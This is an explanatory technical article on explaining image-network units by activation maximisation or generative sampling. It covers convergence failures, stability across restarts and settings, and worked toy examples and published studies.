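# Explaining neurons by activation maximisation or by generative sampling, and how stable the results are

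## What the two methods compute, and what stability and convergence mean

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, by passing numbers through layers of simple calculations. Training sets the weights in those layers automatically, and nobody writes down what each part is for. Interpretability research tries to work this out afterwards, often one unit at a time. A unit is anything that yields a single number for a given input: a neuron, a channel (a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in an image), the score for a class such as "bell pepper", or a learned direction in the space of a layer's activations. For an input x, this number is called the unit's activation and written s(x). Explaining the unit means finding out which inputs make s(x) large.

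Neuroscientists have long asked this question about living cells. *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) traces the approach to the 1950s, when Hubel and Wiesel showed images to a cat while recording from its visual cortex and found a cell that fired for a bar of light at certain positions and angles. The nearest equivalent for a network is to run a large image collection through it and keep the few images that activate the unit most. But the collection may lack the image that would show what the unit responds to, and a photograph contains many things. If a bird on a branch activates the unit, the unit could be responding to the bird or to the branch.

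Researchers therefore also construct inputs from scratch. Activation maximisation searches for one input that activates the unit as strongly as possible. Generative sampling draws many inputs from a probability distribution that combines the unit's response with a prior (a distribution over plausible inputs). Most work on both methods concerns images.

### Activation maximisation

The method looks for

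x* = arg max over x of [ s(x) − λR(x) ]

where "arg max" means the input at which the bracket is largest, as opposed to the largest value itself. R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the input becomes less acceptable, and λ (zero or more) sets how much the penalty counts. The network's weights stay fixed throughout and only x changes. According to Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, the framework goes back to work by Erhan and colleagues, who introduced it in 2009.

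The usual search method is gradient ascent. It starts from a random image, computes the gradient of the bracketed objective with respect to the pixels (the direction in which a small change raises it fastest), moves the image a short way in that direction, and repeats. The objective generally has many peaks, so the method can guarantee at best a local maximum, an input that no small change would improve.

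Without the regulariser R, the results are mostly unreadable. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2^784 possible versions, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and most of them are nonsense. When Nguyen and colleagues maximised the "bell pepper" output of an image classifier with no penalty, they got high-frequency noise that the network classified as a bell pepper but no person would recognise as one. Common choices of R make the pictures smoother by penalising extreme pixel values or large differences between neighbouring pixels, so part of what the viewer sees comes from the penalty.

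### Generative sampling

Sampling starts from the prior p(x), which assigns a probability density to every input before anyone considers the unit. It then reweights the prior by the activation:

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z

This is the tilted distribution. The guidance strength β, which is zero or more, sets how strongly the activation counts. With β = 0, q is the prior. With β = 1, if two inputs are equally probable under the prior and one has an activation 3 higher, that input is about 20 times as probable under q, because e³ is about 20. As β grows, q concentrates on the inputs with the highest activation. Z is the average of exp(βs(x)) over the prior, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The explanation is a set of draws from q, and the viewer looks for what they share and how they differ.

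*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponential form as the distribution that departs least from the prior among those with a required average activation. In the special case where s(x) is the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gives to a class, and β = 1, q is the distribution of images in that class given by Bayes's rule.

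### The Langevin update, with and without noise

Z is an average over every possible image, and nobody can compute it. Langevin sampling gets round the problem because it needs only the gradient of log q, in which Z, being a constant, disappears. Each step is

x ← x + (ε/2)∇log q(x) + √ε·z

Here ε is a small step size, ∇ is the gradient with respect to x, and z is a list of independent random numbers, one for each pixel value, drawn anew at each step from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Since ∇log q(x) = ∇log p(x) + β∇s(x), each step combines a push towards plausible inputs, a push towards high activation, and a random kick. Over many steps, the pushes add up in proportion to the number of steps, while the random kicks partly cancel and add up only in proportion to its square root. Scaling the pushes by ε and the kick by √ε therefore keeps them in balance however small ε is.

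Without the noise, the sampler performs gradient ascent on log q(x), which equals log p(x) + βs(x) minus a constant. Dividing by β does not move the maximum, so the procedure climbs towards the input that maximises s(x) − (1/β)(−log p(x)). This is the activation-maximisation objective, with −log p as the regulariser and λ = 1/β. It leads to a mode of q, a point where the density has a peak. Conversely, Zhou and colleagues show that any regularised search finds a mode of a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so choosing a regulariser implicitly chooses a prior. For instance, a penalty on the squared pixel values amounts to a Gaussian prior centred on a blank image. Nguyen and colleagues use the same interpretation to group the older methods together as samplers with the noise set to zero.

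A method can also fall between maximisation and sampling. *Further and stronger analogy between sampling and optimization* (Dalalyan, 2017) multiplies the variance of the noise by a factor τ and leaves the gradient step unchanged. The chain then samples from a sharpened distribution, proportional to q(x)^(1/τ). If q has one peak, as the paper assumes, this distribution shrinks to a single point at the mode as τ goes to zero. A method that adds very little noise to its updates is therefore much more like a search for the mode than a sampler of q.

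### The mode and the typical sample

In high dimensions, the mode of a distribution usually doesn't look like a typical sample from it, so it matters which of the two a method returns. The difference can be large even in the simplest case.

An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each is a list of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Suppose the prior makes every number an independent draw from a standard Gaussian, with zero standing for mid-grey. The density is highest where all the numbers are zero, so the mode is a flat grey image, but the draws look like television static. Each squared value averages 1, so the squared distance from the origin averages 150,528. The distance itself is therefore about 388, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. *Differentiable Gaussianization Layers for Inverse Problems Regularized by Deep Generative Models* (2021) sets out the general result,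 the Gaussian annulus theorem, by which nearly all the probability lies in a thin shell whose thickness does not grow with the number of dimensions. Zhou and colleagues show that a draw in d dimensions lands within half the usual radius of the origin with probability at most exp(−9d/64). For this image that bound is exp(−21,168), which is less than 10^−9,000.

Samples rarely fall near the mode, even though density is highest there, because density is probability per unit of volume and the region near the origin has almost no volume compared with the shell. Being at the right distance from the origin does not make an input typical either. An image with one pixel value at 388 and the rest at zero lies in the shell, but random sampling will in practice never produce it. *Bayesian inference* (2024) simulates 100,000 random vectors in only 30 dimensions, and none of them is close to a coordinate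 axis.

Let a unit's activation be s(x) = w·x, which measures how well the image matches a fixed pattern w of length 1. The tilted distribution is again a Gaussian with the same spread, but its centre moves from the origin to βw. At β = 5, the mode is a faint, clean copy of the pattern, with an activation of 5. A draw from q also has an activation of 5, give or take about 1, but it looks like static because the pattern has length 5 and the noise has length 388. A viewer would have to average about six thousand draws to reduce the noise to the strength of the pattern. Here the mode clearly shows what the unit detects better than a draw does, so an atypical input can still be useful. The draws are poor because the prior describes images poorly, and sampling reproduces its faults.

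Under a realistic image prior, ordinary samples look like photographs, but the density peaks hold simplified pictures that the usual samplers never return. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) built a sampler that targets regions of high density in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. Its images almost always had higher likelihood than ordinary samples but were worse as photographs. They were blank, cartoon-like or blurred, depending on the noise level at which the sampler started, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image also raised its likelihood. These experiments tested the prior alone, without a unit to maximise. When a search maximises log p(x) + βs(x), the first term still pushes it towards bland images, while the second favours extreme activation.

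Repeating the search many times does not produce draws from q. Zhou and colleagues consider an imperfect optimiser whose outputs scatter around the mode. They show that the outputs cover almost none of the typical region unless the scatter is about as wide as the typical radius, which is 388 in the example. At that width the optimiser has begun to behave like a sampler.

### What "network prior" can mean

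Nobody has a formula for the probability of a photograph, so many methods take the prior from a neural network. The term "network prior" covers arrangements with quite different consequences.

The prior often comes from a separate generative model trained on a large set of images. This model can be a generator, which turns a short code into an image; the one Nguyen and colleagues describe takes a code of 4,096 numbers. The search or the sampling chain then moves through codes instead of pixels, and it can reach only images that the generator can produce. The model can also be a diffusion model, which estimates the gradient of log p for images at each level of added noise. Either way, knowledge from outside the explained network enters the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that with a powerful prior it is unclear whether a visual detail comes from the prior, the explained network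 or both. They found that their own generator could also produce blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images. This shows that the generator has some freedom from its training photographs, but not where a particular wing or eye in an image came from.

The explained network can also act as its own prior, because its outputs, suitably interpreted, define a density over inputs, up to a constant. Samples from that density show what the network has learned about its inputs, including its mistakes, without a second model filling in missing detail. A strange-looking sample is therefore evidence about the network, whereas with a separate generative model it may only reflect a flaw in the generator. However, ordinary classifier training does not make this density match real photographs, so noise may be as probable under it as a photograph of a dog.

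Some authors also use the word for the bias of an untrained network, whose architecture alone makes it produce smooth, image-like patterns more readily than noise.

### Two kinds of convergence

An optimiser converges when x stops changing, at a point where the gradient of the objective is zero. In practice, people rarely run the search until it converges. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) gives a maximum number of updates as the stopping criterion, and Nguyen and colleagues mention stopping once the activation passes a chosen threshold. A search can meet either criterion without having converged.

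A sampling chain keeps moving because each step adds random noise, but the distribution of its position settles. After enough steps, the positions from a thousand runs should together look like a thousand draws from q. A single image cannot confirm this. A chain that stays near one picture may have reached its target distribution, or it may be stuck in one part of it.

Converging to a distribution also takes more steps than converging to a point. Dalalyan compares the two for smooth densities with a single well-behaved peak (strongly log-concave ones). Gradient descent gets within a distance δ of the best point in a number of steps that grows like log(1/δ), while his guarantee for the Langevin chain in d dimensions requires a number proportional to (d/δ²) log(d/δ) to bring its distribution within δ of the target. Halving the error therefore takes a fixed number of extra steps for the optimiser,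 but roughly four times as many steps in total for the sampler. The bound for the chain also contains a term that more steps do not remove, so reducing the error below that term requires a smaller step size.

Trained networks rarely have a single well-behaved peak. *A First Course in Monte Carlo Methods* (2024) warns that when there are several peaks, gradient descent can get stuck in a local optimum, and a Langevin chain may need many iterations to find and explore each mode. A chain with this second problem is said to mix slowly, meaning that it takes a long time to move among all the regions it should visit. However, *User-friendly guarantees for the Langevin Monte Carlo with inaccurate gradient* (2017) identifies a class of distributions, mixtures of single-peaked parts, for which sampling can be efficient even though finding the highest peak is difficult.

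### Three kinds of stability

An explanation is stable if it changes little when something that shouldn't matter changes. The word has at least three meanings in the literature, depending on what is varied.

Stability across restarts means that the same procedure, run on the same unit from different random starts, gives similar results. Results can be similar in activation, appearance or category, so anyone claiming stability has to say which they compared. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied activation maximisation to a model that predicts brain responses, with the brain's face-selective area as the unit. The final activations differed between restarts and the look of the images differed more, yet the images stayed face-like. The restart with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like one. Fixing the random seed does not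 guarantee identical runs either. In that study, small irregularities in low-precision arithmetic made runs with the same seed diverge.

Stability across settings is how little the results change when choices such as λ, β, the step size or the type of regulariser change. Zhou and colleagues prove that a small change in β produces a small change in the tilted distribution q, whereas the distribution obtained by keeping only inputs above an activation threshold can change abruptly. When they raised the required average activation from 7 to 7.08 in a two-dimensional toy problem, the thresholded distribution moved by 0.035 and the tilted one by 0.019, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap. These results are for the target distributions, and the smoothness does not carry over to a sampler that fails to reach its target.

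An explanation is stable across networks if a second network, trained in the same way from a different seed, yields the same explanation. Often there is no obvious unit to compare. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) matched learned feature directions between independently seeded runs of a network that generates candidate molecules. The average similarity of the best match was 0.237, against 0.214 for random directions, and only 2.71 per cent of features scored above 0.5. Such networks are very different from image classifiers, but the difficulty is general, because an explanation can be faithful to a feature that another training run does not produce. Nguyen and colleagues point out that activation maximisation often needs different settings for networks of different depth, so when architectures are compared, the pictures may differ because of the settings rather than what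 the networks learned.

None of these properties makes an explanation informative. A search for the mode of the Gaussian prior ends at the same grey rectangle from every starting point, and that rectangle looks nothing like a typical sample from the prior. A sampler with β = 0 can mix perfectly and produce convincing photographs that have no connection with the unit, and a β that is too small gives nearly the same result. Variation can also be informative. *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025) ran activation maximisation six times from one starting image with every setting fixed, got six somewhat different pictures for each class, and treats the differences as a way to explore what the unit has learned. Nguyen and colleagues mention a unit that responds to both human and lion faces. A procedure that returned the same human face every time would be stable but would miss the unit's response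 to lion faces.

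## Why gradient ascent on a neuron can fail to settle

Activation maximisation starts from a random image and updates it repeatedly. In each update, the program runs a forward pass on the current image to compute the unit's activation, then works back through the layers to find the gradient of that activation with respect to the image. It adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and repeats these steps until a stopping rule ends the run.

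Gradient ascent can fail at any stage. The random starting image may not activate the unit, leaving no gradient to follow. The activation may have no maximum, or it may pass through a function so flat that the gradient is almost zero. An update can overshoot the maximum. Many programs also shift or rotate the image at random before each forward pass, so each update climbs a slightly different function. The stopping rule may end the run far from any maximum.

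Even a unit with two inputs shows how this happens. Let s(x) = max(0, w·x) with w = (3, 4). The function max(0, ·) is called the rectifier, or ReLU, and many image networks apply it after most of their layers. Where 3x₁ + 4x₂ is positive, the activation equals that sum and its gradient is w. Everywhere else, the activation and the gradient are both zero.

### Activations without an upper limit

Suppose the run starts at (0.1, 0.1), where the activation is 0.7, with a step size of 0.1. Each update adds (0.3, 0.4) to the image, which raises the activation by 3 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.5. After a thousand updates the activation has passed 2,500 and is still rising at the same rate. It has no maximum, because doubling the input doubles the activation. Doubling the input also doubles the activation in a network of any depth made only of weighted sums and rectifiers, without constant terms.

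Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, avoided the problem by fixing the image's norm (its length as a vector). After each update, they rescaled the image to the average norm of the training examples. With a norm of 1, the two-input run settles at (0.6, 0.8), where the activation is 5. A norm of 10 gives the same pattern ten times stronger, with an activation of 50. In a deep network, the pattern itself can change with the norm, so the image partly depends on the norm the researcher chose.

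A penalty on large inputs also creates a maximum. If the search maximises s(x) − (λ/2)‖x‖² with λ = 0.5, the gradient is w − 0.5x, which is zero at (6, 8). The activation there is 25/λ = 50, so halving λ doubles it. The activation a run reaches therefore means little unless the reader knows λ.

The square in the penalty matters. *Interpretation of ResNet by Visualization of Preferred Stimulus in Receptive Fields* (2020) uses λ‖x‖ instead, on the grounds that only the direction of the input is of interest, but this would fail for the two-input unit. At a distance r from the origin along w, the activation is 5r and the penalty is λr, so the objective grows without limit if λ is below 5, and the search shrinks the image to zero if λ is above 5.

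Bounds on the pixel values always prevent divergence. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* (2019) clips every value to between 0 and 1 after each update. In the two-input example, the run would end in the corner (1, 1) with an activation of 7, and the resulting image would no longer show that the second input matters more than the first. When Erhan and colleagues tried the same bounds on images of handwritten digits, they got worse results than with the fixed norm alone.

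Decay, another common device, multiplies the image by a number slightly below one after every update. With a decay of 5 per cent and a step size of 0.1, the two-input run settles at (5.7, 7.6). With a step size of 0.2, the run for the same unit settles twice as far from the origin, at twice the activation. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, found that strong decay made the optimisation fail altogether. They tried 300 random combinations of decay, blurring and two kinds of pixel clipping, then chose four after looking at the pictures. They also point out that such operations need not correspond to any penalty R(x). In that case, a run that stops moving may not have reached the maximum of any function.

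### Units that are silent at the start

If the image starts at (−1, −1), w·x is −7, so the activation and its gradient are both zero and the image never changes. The remedies for divergence don't help. Rescaling doesn't change the image's direction, and the squared penalty, with a step size of 0.1, moves the image 5 per cent closer to the origin at each update but never into the region where the unit is active. If the starting points are spread evenly around the origin, half of them fail in this way.

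Rectifiers in earlier layers can also block part of the gradient, which is harder to notice because the activation still rises. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (Linse, Barth and Martinetz, 2024) gives the example of summing max(0, xᵢ) over all pixels, where each pixel ranges from −1 (black) to 1 (white). An entirely white image maximises the sum, but gradient ascent turns only the pixels that start above zero white and leaves the rest unchanged.

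The problem is especially severe for sparse autoencoder features. These are directions in a network's activations, found by a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few of these directions at a time. Training keeps most features at zero for any one input, so the chosen feature will probably be zero on a random image.

One remedy is to maximise the unit's total input, the value before its own rectifier. In the example, w·x then rises from −7 by 2.5 at each update and becomes positive after the third. Erhan and colleagues also maximised the total input, although their units applied a sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of a rectifier. This remedy does not help with rectifiers in earlier layers, and while the total input is negative, the search is increasing a value that the rest of the network never receives. Another remedy is to start from a photograph that already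 activates the unit. However, Nguyen and colleagues note that a search starting from a real image may change it only slightly, so that a picture of a school bus still looks like a bus while the network labels it "ostrich".

Another approach changes the gradient. A leaky rectifier passes on a small fraction of negative values instead of zero, so some gradient always gets through. But with a fraction of 0.01, pixels on the positive side move a hundred times as fast as those on the negative side, and a deep network may compound the difference. Linse and colleagues therefore keep the ordinary rectifier in the forward pass and use a larger fraction only when computing the gradient. They tested this on the class scores of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier. After 500 updates without a regulariser, the mean activation was about 330, compared with 300 using the true gradient. When they replaced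 the rectifiers in both passes, activations in the original network tended to be lower than with no change.

The altered gradient no longer points in the direction of steepest ascent, and it can itself add content to the picture. At a fraction of 0.3, well beyond the best range, pictures for the class "poncho" contained something like animal faces. Linse and colleagues suspect that a part of the network that processes faces was dominating the gradient. Altering the gradient only at the start can limit this risk, and the software in *Source code for visual.redirect_relu* does so for the first 16 iterations. Linse and colleagues tested an ordinary classifier, so the method may not help as much with sparse features, which are inactive far more often.

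### Maximising a probability

A classifier's last layer computes a score, or logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of all the exponentials. A researcher can maximise either a class's score or its probability p, but the probability has a much weaker gradient when p is near 0 or 1. Its rate of change with respect to the class's own score is p(1 − p). With a thousand equally likely classes, p starts at 0.001 and this rate is about 0.001, the same as when p reaches 0.999.

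In the two-input example, suppose a second class has a fixed score of zero, so that the probability of the first is 1/(1 + exp(−w·x)). Once w·x reaches 10, the probability is 0.99995, and an update that used to raise w·x by 2.5 raises it by about 0.0001. The image still never settles, but moves outwards more and more slowly as the probability approaches 1 without reaching it.

A high probability may also reflect low scores for other classes rather than a high score for the class itself, so Zhu and Cangelosi maximise the score in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*. *Feature Visualization* (2017) also reports better pictures from maximising scores, but leaves the reason open. The standard explanation is that maximising the probability pushes down the other classes, while the alternative is that the softmax is hard to optimise through. A reformulation meant to make that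 optimisation easier gave no visible improvement, which is some evidence against the second explanation, though not conclusive.

Maximising the score has a drawback too. Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image that maximises the score for hartebeest, an antelope, will probably also activate the impala unit strongly, because the two animals look alike. They therefore favour the softmax or its logarithm when the aim is to show what distinguishes one unit from the others. The logarithm also removes half of the gradient problem, because its gradient with respect to the class's score is 1 − p, which is close to 1 at the start and vanishes only when the class is nearly certain.

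### Steps too long for the curvature

Even when a maximum exists, the updates can fail to reach it. With the squared penalty and λ = 0.5, each update is x ← x + η(w − 0.5x), where η is the step size. As long as the unit stays active, this multiplies the displacement from the peak at (6, 8) by 1 − 0.5η, so x overshoots the peak when η is above 2. The distance shrinks only if η is below 4. At exactly 4, a run that starts at (0.1, 0.1) alternates forever between that point and (11.9, 15.9), where the activations are 0.7 and 99.3. At 5, the first two updates from the same start lead to (14.85, 19.85) and then to about (−7.3, −9.8), where the unit is inactive.

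In general, the step size near a smooth peak must stay below 2 divided by the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Since the same step size applies to every direction, this limit slows progress in the flatter ones. If the penalty on the second input were a hundred times stronger, the step size would have to stay below 0.04, and the first input would move less than 2 per cent of its remaining distance to the peak at each update. Penalties on differences between neighbouring pixels create this kind of imbalance because they act much more strongly on fine patterns than on broad ones.

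*Feature Visualization* describes preconditioning, a way to even out the curvature. The program represents the image as a sum of waves, scales the waves so that they have equal energy in typical photographs, and updates the waves instead of the pixels. The maxima stay where they were, but the run moves faster in some directions and slower in others, so it may end at a different maximum.

Another common fix is to divide the gradient by its length, as Linse and colleagues and *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* both do. This protects the run from very small or very large gradients. But every update then moves the image by the full step size, even beside a peak, so the image cannot settle unless the step size falls.

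Step decay, which gradually reduces the step size, will halt any of these runs, whether or not there is a maximum nearby. If the step size for the original unit, whose activation has no upper limit, starts at 0.1 and falls by 10 per cent after each update, the step sizes add up to 1. The image moves by (3, 4) in total, the activation rises by 25, and the run appears to have converged. A slower schedule, such as 0.1 divided by the update number, avoids such false halts but can take much longer.

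### Random transformations that keep the image moving

Noise patterns often activate a unit only in one exact position. Randomly shifting, rotating or resizing the image before each forward pass makes these patterns less effective, and *Feature Visualization* finds that even small transformations help a great deal. The objective is then the average activation over all the transformations, but each update uses the gradient for only one of them.

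If the program swaps the two inputs of the example at random before each forward pass, the weights are effectively (3, 4) half the time and (4, 3) the other half. With the squared penalty still at λ = 0.5, the average objective peaks at (7, 7), where the original unit's activation is 49 instead of 50. Optimising for robustness to the swap has therefore moved the optimum. The image doesn't settle at (7, 7) either, because the gradient there is (−0.5, 0.5) or (0.5, −0.5), depending on the swap, and is zero only on average. With a step size of 0.1, the difference between the two inputs fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.32. A step size of 0.01 reduces this to 0.10 but makes the run about ten times slower.

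The transformations set the size and shape of the noise in this movement, so the path doesn't visit images in proportion to the tilted distribution, even though it may look like Langevin sampling. Averaging the gradient over several transformations at each update would reduce the noise, but each transformation would need its own forward and backward pass.

Robustness can also reduce activation considerably. With the true gradient and 500 updates on ResNet18, Linse and colleagues reached a mean activation of about 300 without a regulariser and about 100 when they blurred and slightly rotated the image after every update. They applied the blur and rotation together, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the rotation.

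### Why a flat activation does not show a maximum

Erhan and colleagues continued each run until the activation "does not increase by much anymore". Most of the failures above also satisfy this stopping rule. A silent unit satisfies it at the first update. The unlimited unit does too if the step size is 0.0001, because its activation then rises by only 0.0025 per update. Saturation and step decay also flatten the activation curve.

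Completing a fixed number of updates is even weaker evidence that the ascent has settled. *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation* uses 20 updates, each of length 0.1. Apart from the effects of blurring and resizing, the image can therefore move by at most 2 units in total, the same distance as changing four pixel values from black to white. On ResNet18, the mean activation with the true gradient and no regulariser was about 40 after 10 updates and 300 after 500. Higher values were possible, since the altered gradient reached 330 in the same number of updates.

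The length of the gradient is a better test, provided the gradient is taken of the whole objective, including any penalty, and averaged over the random transformations. If the image's norm is fixed, the test should use only the part of the gradient that would change the image's direction. At (0.6, 0.8) the gradient is still (3, 4), but it points straight outwards, so that part is zero.

A run that passes this test may still not have found the input that activates the neuron most. Linse and colleagues construct a function of one pixel from two leaky rectifiers. With their settings, its value is 0.98 for a white pixel and 0.1 for a black one, with a dip at grey. A run that starts on the dark side of the dip ends at black, where no small change would raise the value. Real networks can have many such local maxima, so separate runs can all settle and still produce different pictures.

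### Divergence and unreadable images in deep networks

When the picture is meaningless, a researcher needs to know whether the run diverged or settled on noise. If it diverged, the norm of the image and the activation keep growing, and a bound or a penalty is the natural fix. If it settled on noise, the image already satisfies the objective, so more updates or a better step size will only refine the noise. The unreadable "bell pepper" that Nguyen and colleagues produced strongly activated its unit, so low activation was not the problem. *Feature Visualization* reports that careful tuning of the step size still leaves noise. Its long runs show some of what the unit detects, but high-frequency patterns dominate the picture.

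The gradient seems to be part of the cause. *Feature Visualization* points to layers that shrink the image by skipping positions or pooling neighbouring ones, which leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggest another cause. In the first layer of the networks they examined, the five edge filters for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five finest. A later unit that uses both kinds would need larger weights for the fine ones, and those weights would amplify fine detail in the gradient.

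The problem persists in recent networks. Zhou and colleagues applied an activation-maximisation method, MACO, to sparse features of DINOv3, an image model that Meta released in 2025. They tuned it to activate each feature about as strongly as the four photographs that activated that feature most, and its images reached an average activation of 16.5 over 100 features. The images still often contained high-frequency artefacts. Since they did activate their features, the artefacts came from the range of images the method allowed.

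The evidence for transformers is harder to interpret. Zhu and Cangelosi compared three convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image, with the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch influence every other. The convolutional networks had between 4.2 and 25.6 million weights, and the transformer had 86 million. All runs adjusted waves instead of pixels, applied random shifts, rotations and changes of scale, and stopped after 1,000 updates. For the class "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spots. The smallest, MobileNet, tended to repeat the insect across the image, while the transformer's pictures were diffuse and had no clear outlines.

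Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that optimisation becomes harder as networks grow, especially for large vision transformers, whose gradients they describe as less informative, but they did not measure this. Their only transformer was also their largest network, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of architecture. They gave every network 1,000 updates, which may have been enough for MobileNet but too few for ViT-B/16. The diffuse pictures could come from unfinished runs, or they could show what the transformer's units respond to most strongly, in which case the runs had settled and longer ones would look the same.

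## Why runs that settle can still disagree

When a unit's activation has several local maxima, the starting image largely determines which one a run reaches. Agreement between runs can also be misleading, because they can all produce the same picture even though the unit responds almost as strongly to many others.

### Separate peaks

A unit with activation s(x) = max(3x₁, 4x₂) responds to either of two patterns. If the image is rescaled to norm 1 after every update, the activation peaks at 3 at (1, 0) and at 4 at (0, 1). Each run climbs whichever term is larger at its starting point. The line 3x₁ = 4x₂ cuts the circle of possible starts into equal halves, so half of all starts lead to each peak, and the split would still be even if the weight 3 were 1. How often restarts reach a peak therefore depends on how many starts lead to it (the size of its basin of attraction), not on the activation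 there or how common the pattern is in real images. A researcher who keeps only the run with the highest activation will get (0, 1) and miss the unit's response to the other pattern.

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, call a unit multifaceted if it responds to several kinds of input, and they call each kind a facet. The "grocery store" unit of an image classifier, for instance, has to respond both to rows of fruit and to a shop front. To see what happens between facets, they blended pairs of photographs and started activation maximisation runs from the blends. When they blended close-up ostrich heads with distant ostriches on a plain, each run produced one kind of picture or the other, not a mixture.

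Starting near a facet doesn't guarantee reaching it. For one hidden unit, runs that began from images as different as a white photocopier and a truck both ended at a yellow dog. Runs that began from photographs of stuffed or sliced peppers ended at whole peppers. Whole peppers may have a larger basin because they are more common in the training photographs, or the network may never have learned to connect stuffing with the class. We can't tell from the pictures alone which explanation is right.

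### What a handful of restarts can miss

If a share p of starts leads to a second kind of image, n independent restarts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 20 per cent, this probability is 0.33 with five restarts and 0.13 with nine, the number Erhan and colleagues used in 2009. Getting it below 0.05 takes 14 restarts, or 59 if only 5 per cent of starts lead to the second kind. Five matching images are therefore weak evidence that there is only one kind, because even if 45 per cent of starts led to a second kind, five restarts would all miss it about one time in twenty.

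The formula also assumes that the starting points cover the space well, but random noise may not. Two noise images differ at every pixel, but averaging over squares of 16 by 16 pixels makes the noise 16 times weaker, so on a broad scale both are close to plain grey. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues notes that runs from different random images often converge to similar results, and this may be part of the reason.

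*Learning from Higher-Layer Feature Visualizations* (2019) trains a generator network to produce images that activate a chosen class, and gives the generator new random weights at each restart. Before any maximisation, the classifier assigned the output of all 1,000 new generators to the same class. The default random weights are small, so every run began in the same small region. To fix this, the paper moved each starting point pseudorandomly before maximisation began.

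Runs can also agree because of the search procedure. *Visualizing Transfer Learning* (2020) searched the codes of a StyleGAN2 generator of human faces, and repeated runs gave similar but not identical people. The only randomness came from a noise input to the generator, so the runs showed only some of the local maxima. Some traits that persisted across many runs, such as apparent gender, turned out to be artefacts of the optimisation. Comparing the faces with pictures made without the generator helped to reveal this, which more restarts of the same procedure would not have done.

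### Directions that barely change the activation

Let s(x) = x₁² + 0.8x₂², again with the norm fixed at 1. The activation is at least 0.8 everywhere on the circle, so the unit responds strongly to every direction, but it reaches its maximum of 1 only at (1, 0) and (−1, 0). With a step size of 0.1, each update multiplies the ratio x₂/x₁ by 1.16/1.2, or about 0.967. A run that starts at 45 degrees from the first axis is at about 35 degrees after 10 updates and within 2 degrees after 100. Unfinished runs from many starting points would therefore show the unit's range better than settled runs, which show only one pattern and its negative.

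A simple cell in the visual cortex responds to stripes of a certain width and angle only when the light and dark bands fall in the right places, whereas a complex cell responds wherever they fall. *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks* (Cadena, Weis and colleagues, 2018) describes a model complex cell whose response stayed above 80 per cent of its maximum for every position of the bands. Maximising that response from six noise images produced the same picture four times. This picture also had the highest activation of the six solutions, and anyone who saw only it would have mistaken the cell for a simple one.

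### Five restarts on a model of the brain

*Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (Bladon and Bent, May 2026) shows how researchers judge restarts in practice. TRIBE v2 predicts activity at about 20,000 points on the human cortex from the internal activations of the video network V-JEPA 2. Bladon and Bent left both networks unchanged and searched for still images that raised the mean predicted activity of one brain region above the mean elsewhere. They ran five restarts for each of seven visual regions, with 3,000 steps per run and the same settings throughout.

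From the first visual area, V1, to the fourth, V4, the patterns became larger and more organised. All five runs for MT, an area that responds to motion, produced streaks like those in a long-exposure photograph, even though the input was a still image. The runs for the place area, which responds to scenes and buildings, produced parallel straight lines. These runs were the most consistent, but Bladon and Bent decline to call the patterns scenes. Every run for the face area contained facial features, but their arrangement differed between runs. Bladon and Bent conclude that the kind of pattern is stable across seeds and only its geometry varies.

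They judged this by eye. They disclose that, in the face column, they replaced one of the five restarts with the clearest face their procedure had ever produced, which makes the agreement look better than it was. With five restarts per region, they could also have missed a second kind of pattern.

Judging by eye is common in this field. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026), which visualises features inside the image generator Stable Diffusion, also relies on it, on the grounds that no measure of human interpretability is generally accepted. But agreement between restarts can be tested without such a measure. People who don't know the target could sort the pictures by region, or a separate network could measure how far apart they are. Either test would need to compare pictures from different units as well as pictures from the same unit. Bladon and Bent could not always tell a V1 restart from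 a V2 restart, so agreement among the V1 pictures is weak evidence about V1 in particular.

The replacement face did not have the highest activation in its column. Bladon and Bent recommend choosing representative pictures by inspection instead of by activation, which avoids showing an obscure picture just because its activation is high. It also lets the viewer's expectations influence the choice, since someone who expects the region to respond to faces will choose the picture that looks most like a face.

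The image they report for the face area reached a predicted activation of 0.339, compared with 0.080 for a photograph of a face, 0.039 for a line drawing and −0.020 for random noise. They tested only one photograph and one drawing, so the fourfold difference between the image and the photograph is a rough figure, but it suggests that the search found something more extreme than a face.

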